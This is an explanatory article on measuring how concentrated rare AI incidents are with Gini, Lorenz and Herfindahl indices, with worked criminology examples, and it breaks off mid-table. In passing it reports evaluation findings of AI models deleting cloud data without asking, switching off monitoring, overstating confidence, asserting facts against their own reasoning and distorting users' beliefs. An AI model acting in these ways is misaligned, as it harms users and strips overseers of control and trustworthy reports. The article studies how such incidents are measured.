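# Gini, Lorenz and Herfindahl indices for rare AI incidents: concentration, rarity and chance

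## AI incidents as counts, and what the three indices compute

A concentration index is a number that summarises how unevenly a total is divided among the people, firms or places that share it. Economists use the Gini coefficient and a graph called the Lorenz curve for incomes, and the Herfindahl index for firms' market shares. Criminologists have applied the Gini coefficient and the Lorenz curve to crimes in city streets. The same arithmetic works for AI incidents, meaning harmful outputs or actions of an AI system counted under a stated rule. These incidents may be divided among users, prompts, models, developers or places.

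Measuring how concentrated incidents are helps developers choose a response. If a few accounts produce most of the harm, a developer can suspend or watch those accounts, and if a few kinds of prompt do, it can block them. If the harm is spread thinly over millions of ordinary conversations, the developer has to change the model itself. A statement like "1% of users account for all the incidents" may not justify suspensions, because serious incidents are so rare that most users would have none, and a few would have all of them, even if every user carried the same risk.

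### What goes into a count

Any index is computed from counts. Those counts depend on the choice of unit, the definition of an incident, the time window and the exposure, which is how much opportunity each unit had to produce incidents.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used Claude models to rate 1.5 million conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chat service, for their potential to distort what users believe, how they judge right and wrong, or what they do. Privacy restrictions limited the team to single transcripts, so the unit of counting is the conversation, and the results don't show whether a thousand severe conversations came from a thousand people or from fifty. The team's first filter also discards conversations in which the user shows malicious intent, so the data leave out the users a developer would first consider suspending.

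The number of incidents depends heavily on the rule for counting them, as OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September, shows. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks of its own staff, had the new model regenerate the last turn of each in a simulated workspace, and had a monitoring model grade the result for misaligned behaviour from 0 to 4. Severity 3 means conduct that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking or switching off a monitoring system. The monitor flagged 34 tasks at severity 3 or above and about 7,400 (13.62%) at severity 1 or 2, where overstated confidence is a typical fault. Lowering the threshold from 3 to 1 would multiply the number of incidents by more than two hundred without any change in the model.

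Graders also err near a threshold. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of their classifier's ratings fell within one severity level of a human's. A conversation that the classifier rates severe and a human would rate moderate falls within that margin, but it still adds one to the severe count.

The time window matters because rates drift. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT traffic. For the median category, the rate varied more while a single model was deployed than it changed from one model to its successor. OpenAI's updates to the models' standing instructions may explain part of that variation.

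About 8% of Claude.ai conversations on relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential for distortion, compared with less than 1% of those on software development, but software development made up about 40% of all conversations. A raw count of incidents by topic therefore combines a topic's risk with its exposure, meaning how often people bring it up. A raw count by user likewise combines the risk per conversation with how much each person uses the system.

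### How rare the incidents are

Williams and colleagues sampled about 700,000 ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.4 from 12 to 26 March 2026 and had another model grade the final turn of each. The rates ranged from 2.2 to 322.3 per 100,000 turns. A few of them appear below with the figures from the other two works.

| Incident | Unit | Rate | Roughly one in | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts the model presents as true against its own reasoning (GPT-5.4) | assistant turn | 322.3 per 100,000 | 310 | Williams and colleagues |
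| Unsafe help with self-harm or suicide (GPT-5.4) | assistant turn | 3.7 per 100,000 | 27,000 | Williams and colleagues |
| Severe potential to distort beliefs (Claude) | conversation | 0.076% | 1,300 | Sharma and colleagues |
| Signs that a user did act against their own values (Claude) | conversation | 0.018% | 5,600 | Sharma and colleagues |
| Misaligned action of severity 3 or above (GPT-6 Astra) | simulated coding task | 0.063% | 1,600 | OpenAI |

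The rows cannot be used to rank the companies, because the units and the rules differ. The highest rate is almost 90 times the lowest, but even the most common of these incidents occurs in fewer than one in 300 turns.

N is the number of units, M is the number of incidents, and λ = M/N is the mean count per unit. In the Claude.ai data, N is 1.5 million conversations and the rate is 0.076%, so M is about 1,140 and λ is 0.00076. These counts are sparse, meaning that M is well below N and most units have a count of zero. Grouping the conversations by user would not change that much, because at the average rate a user with 100 conversations in the week would have an average of 0.076 severe ones. The absolute numbers are still large, and Sharma and colleagues estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 a day with severe potential to distort beliefs.

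Some counts are zero. Sharma and colleagues detected no conversation in which a user had demonstrably adopted a value judgement that was not their own, but they warn that users who come to regret something may never return to the chat to mention it. OpenAI recorded no case of severity 4. GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 also produced no extremist violations on OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a test set of requests that had made earlier models misbehave. Yet such violations occurred in the real traffic of all three models, and in GPT-5.4's traffic at a rate of 4.6 per 100,000 turns. To avoid estimating a rate of zero from a count of zero, Williams and colleagues use (M + ½)/(N + 1), which adds half an incident to M, the number the graders found.

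### The three indices on one small table

Let xⱼ be the jth-highest count among the N units, and let sⱼ = xⱼ/M be that unit's share of all incidents. The criminology paper *More Places than Crimes* (Bernasco and Steenbeek, 2016) gives an invented example of 100 crimes in ten places, small enough to check by hand.

| Rank j | Crimes xⱼ | Share sⱼ | Running total of shares | j × sⱼ | sⱼ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
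| 1 | 22 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.0484 |
| 2 | 18 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.0324 |
| 3 | 17 | 0.17 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.0289 |
| 4 | 12 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.0144 |
| 5 | 11 | 0.11 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.0121 |
| 6 | 8 | 0.08 | 0.88 | 0.48 | 0.0064 |
| 7 | 6 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.42 | 0.0036 |
| 8 | 3 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.24 | 0.0009 |
| 9 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.0004 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.0001 |
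| Sum | 100 | 1.00 | | 3.54 | 0.1476 |

The Lorenz curve plots the running total of shares against the fraction of units that it covers:

L(j/N) = s₁ + s₂ + … + sⱼ

In the example it passes through 40% of crimes at 20% of places and through 80% of crimes at half the places. If every place had ten crimes, the curve would be a straight diagonal. (Economists usually rank from the poorest upwards, so their curve sags below the diagonal instead of bulging above it. The information is the same.)

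A top share, such as "the top 20% of places hold 40% of the crimes", is a single point on the Lorenz curve. It is easy to quote, but the writer chooses the cut-off. Bernasco and Steenbeek found no accepted standard for that choice in criminology, which made studies hard to compare, so they recommend the whole curve.

The Gini coefficient is the area between the curve and the diagonal, divided by the whole area above the diagonal. For counts in descending order this comes to

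G = (N + 1 − 2 Σ j·sⱼ) / N

and the table gives (11 − 7.08)/10 = 0.392. There is another route to the same number that may be easier to picture. Draw two places at random, allowing the same place twice, and take the difference between their counts. On average it is 7.84 crimes, and half of that, divided by the mean of 10 crimes per place, is again 0.392. The coefficient is 0 when all units are equal. When one unit has everything it is 1 − 1/N, so 0.90 for ten places and practically 1 for ten thousand.

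The Herfindahl index, or HHI, is the sum of the squared shares:

HHI = Σ sⱼ²

The Herfindahl index here is 0.1476, or 1,476 on the scale up to 10,000 that comes from squaring percentages. It ranges from 1/N, when all N units are equal, to 1. Its reciprocal is the number of equal units that would give the same index, an interpretation that Adajar, Berndt and Conti (2019), in *The Surprising Hybrid Pedigree of Measures of Diversity and Economic Concentration*, trace to the economist Morris Adelman. Since 1/0.1476 is about 6.8, the ten unequal places are as concentrated as 6.8 equal ones would be.

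### Incomes and market shares

Corrado Gini published his coefficient in 1912 as a measure of income inequality. It depends only on relative shares, which suits incomes, since a country does not become more equal by having more people. This is a flaw when measuring markets because, as Adajar and colleagues note, a monopoly and an industry of a thousand equal firms both score 0.

Albert Hirschman wanted the number of units to count when he devised his index in 1945, for a book on foreign trade. The economics blog Conversable Economist quotes his reason: he was after "control by the few", which can come about because one of many producers is very large or because only a few producers exist. Orris Herfindahl reinvented the index five years later in a dissertation on the steel industry. Both elements show when one splits the sum:

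HHI = 1/N + Σ (sⱼ − 1/N)²

For the ten places, their number contributes 0.1000 to the index and their inequality contributes 0.0476. Because the index squares each share, it also responds to differences at the top of the ranking that a top share can miss. In the blog's example, one firm has 50% of sales, three have 10% each and twenty have 1% each, so the HHI is 2,820. If the four largest firms had 20% each instead, the top-four share would still be 80%, but the HHI would drop to 1,620.

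Adajar and colleagues explain that, under one standard model of competition among a few firms, a market's HHI rises in proportion to the industry's profit margin. Under the 2010 US merger guidelines, a merger was presumed to increase market power if it raised the HHI by more than 200 points to a level above 2,500. This reasoning is about prices, so neither it nor the thresholds carry over to AI incidents.

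Another reading of the index does carry over. The statistician Edward Simpson proposed the same sum in 1949 as a measure of diversity in nature, namely the probability that two organisms drawn at random belong to the same species. With incidents it becomes the probability that two of them fall on the same unit and so form a repeat pair. If the draw may pick the same incident twice, this probability is the HHI. If the two incidents must be different ones, it is

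Σ xⱼ(xⱼ − 1) / (M(M − 1))

which for the table is 1,376/9,900, or 0.139. With 100 crimes in ten places the two versions nearly agree. They come apart when incidents are few: five incidents on five different units make an HHI of 0.2, while the second formula gives 0, because no unit has been hit twice.

### Incidents come whole

Money can be divided almost without limit, so a perfectly equal distribution of income is always possible in theory, but a crime or a harmful reply cannot be split between units, so an equal distribution is not always possible. Bernasco and Steenbeek give the example of ten places with one crime each, which have a Gini coefficient of 0. If half of the crimes are deleted at random, five places have one crime and five have none. The coefficient rises to 0.50, although nothing about the places has changed.

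They also recall an early case from Minneapolis, where Sherman and colleagues reported in 1989 that all 4,166 robbery calls in their data came from 2.2% of the city's addresses. The city had some 115,000 addresses, so the calls could have come from at most 3.6% of them, even if each had come from a different address. The 2.2% figure is much less striking when compared with that maximum, which Sherman and colleagues gave themselves.

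In a purer example from the AI data, 0.063% of the coding tasks in OpenAI's simulation account for 100% of the severe flags. This would be true whatever the risk of each task, because GPT-6 Astra answered each task once. No task could get more than one flag, so the 34 flags had to be on 34 different tasks.

### Counts and the risk behind them

What a unit has done so far is its observed count. What one usually wants to know is its underlying risk, the rate at which it would produce incidents in the long run, and of this the count is only a noisy sample. How noisy follows from the Poisson distribution. Suppose every unit has many opportunities for an incident, each with the same tiny probability, and no incident makes another more likely. The probability that a given unit has exactly k incidents is then very nearly

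P(k) = λᵏ e^(−λ) / k!

The variance of this distribution equals its mean, λ. The counts that it predicts for units of equal risk are the Poisson baseline.

If 1,000 users carry the same risk and there are 100 incidents, λ = 0.1. The formula then gives about 905 users with no incidents, 90 with one and five with two or more. Those five users account for about ten of the 100 incidents, but suspending them would prevent, on average, only half an incident in the next period, because each has the same underlying risk of 0.1 as everyone else.

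The same λ describes a case that Williams and colleagues raise against their own method, a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations would contain 0.1 such failures on average, and about nine in ten such simulations would contain none.

Totals are much more reliable than the counts for single units. The standard deviation of a Poisson count is the square root of its mean, so the 34 severe flags for GPT-6 Astra have an uncertainty of about 6. The older model GPT-5.6 Sol received 73 on the same tasks. If the flags are independent, the gap of 39 is nearly four times its standard deviation of about 10, and chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large. These totals are therefore enough to compare the two models, even though each of the 54,218 tasks gives only a single yes or no.

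If units differ in underlying risk, their counts vary more than the Poisson distribution allows, with variance equal to λ plus the variance of the risks. Statisticians call this excess variance overdispersion. Risky users or prompts produce it in sparse counts, but so do unequal exposure and incidents that arrive in bursts.

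## What the indices read when incidents fall at random

Each index is at its lowest when every unit has the same count, which almost never happens by chance. Safer Streets' *Measuring Crime Concentration (Part 1)*, a 2025 article from a British project on crime hotspots, calculates the probability for crimes that fall at random on equally risky places. With ten crimes and ten places, the probability that every place gets exactly one is about 1 in 2,800. With 100 crimes and 100 places, it is 9 × 10⁻⁴³. When there are fewer crimes than places, the nearest possible outcome to equality is that no place gets more than one crime. For 100 crimes in 1,000 places, the probability of that is 0.6%.

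Units of equal risk therefore end up with unequal counts, and every index shows some concentration. The Poisson baseline lets us calculate how much.

### The Gini coefficient of Poisson counts

In terms of the average difference between two randomly drawn units, with counts X₁ and X₂, the Gini coefficient is

G = E|X₁ − X₂| / (2λ)

where E stands for the average over all possible outcomes. To find this average, imagine the incidents arriving one at a time. While two units are level, the next incident to hit either of them opens a gap of one. Once one unit is ahead, the next incident is as likely to narrow the gap as to widen it, because both have the same risk, so on average it leaves the gap unchanged. The expected gap grows only while the two units are tied. If both means rise by a small amount dt, the chance of a new incident on one or the other is 2dt, and the expected gap grows by 2dt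 times the probability of a tie.

When the mean count is t, the probability of a tie is the sum of the squared Poisson probabilities:

P(tie) = Σ (tᵏ e^(−t) / k!)² = e^(−2t) I₀(2t)

I₀ is a modified Bessel function, a standard function that most statistics packages and spreadsheets can compute. Here it is shorthand for the series I₀(2t) = 1 + t² + t⁴/4 + t⁶/36 + … Adding up the growth of the gap from t = 0 to t = λ and dividing by 2λ gives

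G = (1/λ) ∫₀^λ e^(−2t) I₀(2t) dt = e^(−2λ) [I₀(2λ) + I₁(2λ)]

where I₁(2λ) = λ + λ³/2 + λ⁵/12 + … is the next function in the same family. The Gini coefficient of equally risky units is thus the probability that two of them are tied, averaged over the period of observation. When incidents are rare, nearly all units are tied at zero nearly all the time, so the coefficient is close to 1.

Vila and Saulo (2025), in *On the bias of the Gini estimator*, give the same closed form. (Their text misprints the exponent once, but their formula for the bias has it right.) They start from a sum that is easy to check by hand. If F(k) is the probability that a unit has k incidents or fewer, then

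G = Σ F(k)[1 − F(k)] / λ

For λ = 1, the values of F are 0.368, 0.736, 0.920, 0.981, 0.996 and so on. The products F(1 − F) are 0.233, 0.194, 0.074, 0.019 and 0.004, and with the small remaining terms they add up to 0.524.

The table gives the result for several values of λ, along with the shares of incidents in the units with the highest counts. These figures assume a large number of units with identical risk.

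| λ | Units with no incident | Gini | Share held by top 10% | Share held by top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.0% | 0.990 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 90.5% | 0.909 | 100% | 14.8% |
| 0.5 | 60.7% | 0.674 | 41.3% | 6.4% |
| 1 | 36.8% | 0.524 | 30.4% | 4.4% |
| 2 | 13.5% | 0.386 | 23.8% | 3.3% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 0.177 | 15.9% | 1.9% |

For small λ the formula reduces to about 1 − λ, which is also roughly the share of units with no incident. The reason is that a Gini coefficient splits into two parts. If a share p₀ of the units have a count of zero, then

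G = p₀ + (1 − p₀) G₊

where G₊ is the coefficient among the remaining units. In sparse counts nearly all the remaining units have exactly one incident, so G₊ is tiny (0.005 at λ = 0.01) and p₀ makes up almost the whole figure. For the Claude.ai conversations with severe potential to distort beliefs, where λ was 0.00076, the coefficient is 0.999. That is another way of writing that fewer than one conversation in a thousand was severe.

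Leaving out the units with no incident does not remove the effect of chance. Vila and Saulo (2025), in *On the bias of the Gini coefficient estimator for zero-truncated Poisson distributions*, derive G₊ for units of equal risk. G₊ starts near 0, rises to about 0.29 around λ = 2, then falls, so it too changes with the number of incidents.

At the other end of the table, the Gini coefficient falls slowly, roughly as 1/√(πλ). It is still 0.056 when identical units average 100 incidents each.

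The Gini coefficient of a small sample can also be biased in the statistical sense, meaning that its average differs from the population's Gini coefficient. Vila and Saulo show that the usual estimator is biased for Poisson counts, though not always in the same direction. With a sample of two units, it is too low by e^(−2λ) on average. With 25 units and λ = 1, their formula gives an average estimate of 0.533, slightly above the true 0.524. They tested a correction on simulated samples of 25 to 100 units, and it brought the average estimate closer to the Gini coefficient of the counts, not of the underlying risks. At λ = 0.1, an unbiased estimator would still average 0.909 for units of equal risk.

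### The share held by the top 1%

The top shares in the table follow from a property of the Poisson distribution, k·P(k) = λ·P(k − 1). Units with at least k incidents therefore account for a share of all incidents equal to the probability that a unit has at least k − 1. At λ = 1, for example, 26% of units have two or more incidents and together account for 63% of the total. Safer Streets uses the same property to draw the Lorenz curve that chance would produce.

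If at most 1% of units have an incident, the top 1% have all the incidents. The share of units with at least one incident is 1 − e^(−λ), which is 0.995% at λ = 0.01. In general, the top fraction p of units have all the incidents when λ is at most −ln(1 − p), which is 0.105 for the top 10%. The rate of serious AI incidents per user is often lower than that, so a report that 1% or 10% of users caused all of them may contain no information about the users.

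Chance alone can reproduce some well-known rules of thumb. Among units of equal risk, the top 20% hold about 80% of the incidents when the mean number of incidents per unit, λ, is 0.3. Criminologists have a "law of crime concentration", based on David Weisburd's finding that half of a city's crime occurs on roughly 4% of its streets. Equally dangerous streets would also fit this law if there were about one crime for every eleven or twelve streets. Fitting the law is therefore weak evidence that risk differs between streets unless crimes far outnumber streets. In cities where they do, this result doesn't make the law an artefact.

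Prieto Curiel (2019), in *Is crime concentrated or are we simply using the wrong metrics?*, tested the usual measures on 10,000 simulated populations in which everyone had the same risk of crime. The populations differed only in their crime rate, which ranged from almost zero to one crime per person. The Gini coefficient rose steadily as crime became rarer. The share of crime suffered by the top 10% of people rose abruptly at low crime rates, reaching 100%. Prieto Curiel concludes that most measures of crime concentration show only that crime is rare or that it fluctuates.

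Prieto Curiel also gives the example of The Hague, which has 14,375 street segments and where the police registered 430 sexual offences over three years. At most 3% of the segments could have had an offence, so the "top 5%" must include segments with none, and the data don't determine which ones.

### The Herfindahl index and the number of incidents

The expected Herfindahl index follows from Simpson's reading of it, as the probability that two randomly drawn incidents share a unit. With probability 1/M the draw picks the same incident twice, and then the units match automatically. Otherwise it picks two different incidents, which land on the same one of N equally risky units with probability 1/N. Hence

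E[HHI] = 1/M + (1 − 1/M)/N

The second term is at most 1/N, the value for perfectly equal units. The first term depends only on the number of incidents, and when counts are sparse it is much larger than the second. The expected index is about 101 times the value for equal units at λ = 0.01, and about twice that value at λ = 1.

Suppose that a developer with a million users records five serious incidents in a month, each from a different user. The Herfindahl index is then 0.2, or 2,000 points. The Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, part of the 2023 US merger guidelines, calls a market highly concentrated above 1,800 points and gives the example of five equal firms, which also comes to 2,000. This threshold appears to be still in force, since Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026), a legal practice guide, describes the 2023 guidelines as continuing to shape the agencies' reviews.

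By that threshold, any set of five or fewer incidents is highly concentrated, however the incidents are spread across users. With six incidents on six users, the index drops to 1,667 points, below the threshold, although the sixth incident gives the developer no evidence about whether the users differ. Five equal firms in a market are few because they make all the sales. The five users are the ones who happened to have incidents this month, and next month there will probably be five others.

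The reciprocal of the index, the equivalent number of equal units, has the same weakness, because in sparse counts it is slightly less than M, the number of incidents. If a developer reports that incidents are "as concentrated as if 990 users caused them", the figure of 990 mostly reflects how many incidents there were.

The information about users is in the repeat pairs. If R is their number, then

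HHI = 1/M + 2R/M²

so two datasets with the same M can differ in their index only through R. For equally risky units the expected number of repeat pairs is M(M − 1)/(2N). With 1,000 incidents among 100,000 users that is about 5, which contributes 0.00001 to an index of 0.00101.

### Fewer incidents, shorter periods and finer units

All three indices change when λ does, and λ changes for many reasons unrelated to who is at risk. Suppose all users are at equal risk and an update halves a model's incident rate, so that the mean per user drops from 1 to 0.5. The Gini coefficient rises from 0.524 to 0.674, the share of the top 10% rises from 30% to 41%, and the expected Herfindahl index rises by half. The users are still at equal risk, but someone who looked only at these figures might conclude that a small group of high-risk users remained and that the developer should now concentrate on them.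 Prieto Curiel warns of the same mistake in policing, where a city might focus on fewer victims because an index has risen, even though crime is no more concentrated than before.

A stricter definition of an incident raises the Gini coefficient, as a safer model does. In OpenAI's simulated coding tasks, each task either received a flag or did not, so the coefficient equals the share of tasks without a flag. It is 0.9994 for flags of severity 3 and above, and would fall to 0.86 if all flags from severity 1 upwards were counted.

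Observing for less time also lowers λ. Mohler, Brantingham and colleagues point out in *Reducing bias in estimates for the law of crime concentration* that a single crime gives a Gini coefficient of practically 1, because one place has all the crime, and that the coefficient falls as other places have crimes. They simulated 1,000 places with unequal risks, where the riskiest 5% accounted for about 22% of the crime in the long run. After the first few crimes, the measured share of the top 5% was close to 100%, and it came near 22% only after several thousand crimes. Averaging several short datasets would not have helped, because the curves for all 50 simulated datasets lay above the true value, so the errors do not cancel out.

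Their data on homicides in Chicago show how much the choice of period can matter. The city had 8,911 homicides from 2001 to 2017, and the team divided it into 6,524 squares. An average year has 524 homicides, or 0.08 per square, and at that rate squares of equal risk would have a Gini coefficient of 0.93. Over all 17 years, λ is 1.37 homicides per square, and the Gini coefficient expected from chance alone falls to 0.46. In a simulation fitted to the Chicago data, the ordinary Gini coefficient settled at its true value only after more than 20,000 homicides, or almost forty years at Chicago's rate.

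This kind of calculation can also check published figures. Mohler and colleagues report that, on yearly counts, the top 5% of squares account for about 35% of Chicago's homicides. But 5% of the grid is 326 squares. With just one homicide each, they would already account for 62% of an average year's total, and if fewer than 326 squares had any homicides, the top 5% would account for all of them. The 35% must therefore refer to a smaller group of squares than the text states.

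Braga, Papachristos and Hureau studied an even sparser case, gun violence in Boston, with 7,359 incidents over 29 years on 28,530 street units. That averages fewer than 254 incidents a year, which could affect at most 0.9% of the units. Braga and colleagues acknowledge, in a passage that Mohler and colleagues quote, that "even a purely random distribution might produce the observed clustering" in a single year.

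Dividing the same incidents among more units lowers λ again. A developer might count by user, by conversation or by single message, and the finer the unit, the more concentrated the incidents will look. In *What are we measuring?*, Davies, Birks and Smith report this pattern for violent and sexual offences in West Yorkshire. Smaller areas and shorter periods gave more pronounced concentration, but also hotspots that changed more from one period to the next. They present this as a trade-off, since concentrated crime offers more scope for prevention and stable hotspots are easier to plan for. Part of the trade-off may be due to chance, though. If a place ranks high because of one unlucky month, there is no particular reason for it to rank high again, so some of the extra concentration at fine scales is of no use for prevention.

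### Two populations with nearly the same indices

So far the units have mostly had equal risk. The indices would still be useful if they were clearly higher when risks differ. We can test this by comparing two invented populations, each with 100,000 users and 1,000 incidents (λ = 0.01).

In population A, all users carry the same risk. In population B, risk varies from user to user according to a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves for positive quantities. One parameter, the shape, controls how unequal the values are, and a smaller shape means more inequality. Vila and Saulo give the Gini coefficient of a gamma distribution with shape α:

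G = Γ(2α + 1) / (2^(2α) Γ(α + 1)²)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. Population B has a shape of 0.1, so the Gini coefficient of its underlying risk is 0.88. The riskiest 10% of its users carry about 80% of the total risk, and the riskiest 1% carry just under a quarter. The safer half of the users together carry less than a thousandth. If a developer could see these risks directly, A and B would call for quite different responses.

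What the developer sees is counts. These are the expected numbers of users with each count:

| Incidents per user | Users in A | Users in B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99,005 | 99,051 |
| 1 | 990 | 900 |
| 2 | 5 | 45 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 3 |
| 4 or more | almost 0 | 0.2 |

The observed Gini coefficient is 0.990 for A and 0.991 for B. In both populations, the top 1% of users account for every incident. The Herfindahl index is 0.00101 for A and 0.00111 for B, or about 10 and 11 points on the scale up to 10,000. Rounded to two decimals, as is usual, the Gini is 0.99 for both populations, although one has no differences in risk and the other has extreme differences.

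The Gini coefficient could hardly have distinguished patterns of risk any better, because its possible range is so narrow. With 1,000 incidents among 100,000 users, it must lie between 0.99, when every incident falls on a different user, and 0.99999, when all of them fall on one user.

B has about 48 users with more than one incident and about 55 repeat pairs, while A has five of each. The elevenfold difference in repeat pairs separates the two Herfindahl indices, but each index also includes a 1/M term, which hides most of that difference. This term depends only on the number of incidents and is 0.001 in both populations.

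Suspending every user who had an incident would also have different effects in A and B. In A, it would remove 995 users who are no riskier than the rest and prevent about 10 of the next 1,000 incidents. In B, it would remove about 950 users and prevent about 100 of the next 1,000. Most incidents in B would still happen because most of its high-risk users have not yet had one and would not be suspended.

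Longer observation distinguishes the two populations if their risks stay constant. The next table shows the indices for both over periods up to 100 times as long. The bottom row gives the indices of the underlying risks, which the observed indices approach in the long run.

| Length of observation | Incidents | λ | Gini, A | Gini, B | HHI, A | HHI, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 period | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.990 | 0.991 | 0.00101 | 0.00111 |
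| 10 periods | 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.909 | 0.950 | 0.00011 | 0.00021 |
| 100 periods | 100,000 | 1 | 0.524 | 0.901 | 0.00002 | 0.00012 |
| No limit | | | 0 | 0.883 | 0.00001 | 0.00011 |

When users average one incident each, the two are easy to tell apart. But by then A's coefficient has changed by almost half, although its users and their risks have stayed the same. A Gini of 0.909 measured over ten periods in one population and 0.991 measured over one period in another would therefore not show that the second is more concentrated.

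### A seasonal pattern in West Yorkshire

*Part 1* set out the effect of chance in theory, and the Safer Streets team then came across it in real data in *Measuring Crime Concentration (Part 2)*, also from 2025. They counted antisocial behaviour incidents in three years of West Yorkshire police records by month and by census area (usually 1,000 to 3,000 residents), and calculated a Gini coefficient for each month. The coefficient rose every winter and fell every summer.

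Incidents may be less concentrated in summer partly because there are more of them. Over the three years, λ ranged from 0.82 incidents per area in the quietest month to 2.26 in the busiest. The Poisson formula gives Gini coefficients of 0.57 and 0.36 for these values, so chance alone would change the coefficient by about 0.2 even if every area were equally prone to trouble. Warm weather and long evenings may also spread incidents out, since antisocial behaviour mostly happens outdoors and people then gather in more places.

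To test this, the team scattered each month's number of incidents at random over the areas. The simulated incidents had no real concentration, yet their Gini coefficient also rose and fell with the seasons. When the team subtracted the simulated coefficient from the actual one, the seasonal pattern disappeared. The difference was, if anything, slightly higher in the months when the actual coefficient was low.

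The simulation shows that the winter peaks need no behavioural explanation. The remainder is harder to interpret. When λ changed in populations A and B, the coefficient moved much less in the unequal population than in the equal one. The areas of West Yorkshire surely differ in risk, so the simulated coefficient should vary more than the actual one. Subtracting it would remove too much in the quiet months, which could produce the slight reverse pattern even if the real concentration never changed.

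The team repeated the comparison for violent crime and possession of weapons. Violent crime, at about 11,000 incidents a month, had a Gini coefficient well above that of random data. For possession of weapons, at about 210 a month, the coefficient was nearly the same as for random data, and Safer Streets attributes almost all of the apparent concentration to the low count. Spread over roughly 1,400 areas, 210 incidents give a mean (λ) of about 0.15 per area, and at that mean chance alone produces a coefficient of 0.87. Weapons offences may still be spread unevenly over West Yorkshire. Population B's coefficient is only 0.001 above the chance value, even though a tenth of its users carry four fifths of the risk.

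## Corrections that change the baseline of the index

The Gini coefficient and the Herfindahl index both measure distance from perfect equality, which is impossible when there are fewer incidents than users. Criminologists and economists have proposed several other baselines. We can test these on populations A and B, which each have 100,000 users and 1,000 incidents. Everyone in A carries the same risk, while in B the riskiest 10% carry about 80% of it. A good correction would give A and B clearly different values. It would also give each population the same value after one period of observation as after a hundred, since the risks do not change.

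### The most equal distribution possible

Bernasco and Steenbeek keep the Lorenz curve but replace the diagonal. When there are M incidents and N units, and M is smaller than N, the most even outcome is that M units have one incident each and the rest have none. The Lorenz curve of that outcome rises in a straight line to 100% over the first M/N of the units and then stays flat. Their adjusted Gini coefficient is the area between this curve and the observed curve, divided by the whole area above this curve.

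The formula follows from the areas. The region above the new line is a triangle with height 1 and base M/N, so its area is M/(2N). The area between the observed curve and the old diagonal is G/2, and of this, ½ − M/(2N) lies between the diagonal and the new line. Subtracting the second from the first and dividing by the triangle gives

G_adj = 1 − (N/M)(1 − G)

When M is equal to N or larger, the coefficient stays as it was. For ten places where one has three crimes and two have one each, G is 0.78 and the adjusted coefficient is 1 − 2 × 0.22 = 0.56. (Bernasco and Steenbeek print 0.58, but their formula gives 0.56.)

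Bernasco and Steenbeek tried the adjustment on police records from The Hague, which has 14,375 street segments. The ordinary coefficient was 0.86 for assaults and 0.73 for break-ins, so assaults looked more concentrated. But there were only 7,135 assaults, fewer than the number of segments, and the adjustment lowers their coefficient to 0.72. The 37,121 break-ins outnumber the segments, so their coefficient remains 0.73. Bernasco and Steenbeek conclude that the two crimes are about equally concentrated.

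The weakness of the method is that chance almost never produces the most equal outcome. The assaults fell on 23% of the segments, and Bernasco and Steenbeek compare this with a possible 50%. If all segments were equally dangerous, the assaults would have fallen on about 39%. The adjusted coefficient for equal risk is therefore above zero, and for small λ it is approximately

G_adj ≈ λ − (5/6)λ²

The adjusted coefficient rises with λ to 0.524 at λ = 1, where the adjustment stops, and then falls like the ordinary coefficient. Below λ = 1, greater rarity therefore raises the ordinary coefficient but lowers the adjusted one.

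In The Hague, this happens not to distort the comparison between assaults and break-ins. Equally dangerous streets would give 0.35 for assaults and 0.34 for break-ins, so chance adds about the same amount to both. For the city's 430 sexual offences, equal risk would give only 0.03, so comparing their adjusted coefficient with that of the break-ins would be misleading.

The adjusted coefficient is 0.010 for population A and 0.098 for population B, a much clearer difference than between the unadjusted values of 0.990 and 0.991. But both adjusted values rise with the number of periods. B reaches 0.504 after ten periods, and A reaches 0.524 after a hundred. Someone who compared these two figures would conclude that A, whose users have identical risks, was the more concentrated group.

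There is a second problem, which shows when one writes the coefficient in terms of K₁, K₂, K₃ and so on, the numbers of units with at least one, two or three incidents. The difference between two counts is their sum minus twice the smaller one. The smaller count is at least k only if both are, which is true of Kₖ² of the N² possible draws of two units. Adding these up gives

G = 1 − (K₁² + K₂² + …)/(NM)

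and, after the adjustment,

G_adj = 1 − (K₁² + K₂² + …)/M²

As long as there are fewer incidents than units, the adjusted coefficient does not depend on N, the number of units. Suppose 1,000 incidents fall on 990 users, ten of whom have two each. The adjusted coefficient is 0.02 whether the service has 2,000 users or a million. If all users had equal risk, chance would produce about 250 pairs of incidents on the same user in a service with 2,000 users, so ten would be surprisingly few. With a million users, chance would produce about 0.5 such pairs on average, so ten would be strong evidence that some users are riskier than others or that incidents come in bursts.

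### Only the units that had an incident

Another method leaves out every unit with a count of zero. Bernasco and Steenbeek trace it to a suggestion Fox and Tracy made in 1988 for studies of offenders, where researchers generally calculate the Gini coefficient only for people who have offended at least once. It has since spread to research on places. Chalfin, Kaplan and Cuellar (2021), in *Measuring Marginal Crime Concentration*, call it particularly common and give its rationale, that crimes can only be concentrated where they occur.

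The choice of baseline can reverse a finding. In *Compared to what?*, Eck, Lee and colleagues (2017) grouped Cincinnati's crimes into units of four sizes and calculated each coefficient with and without the crime-free units.

| Unit | Gini, all units | Gini, units with crime | Share of top 10%, all units | Share of top 10%, units with crime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Address | 0.90 | 0.37 | 80% | 38% |
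| Street segment | 0.80 | 0.57 | 63% | 45% |
| Grid cell (2,500 feet square) | 0.66 | 0.60 | 45% | 40% |
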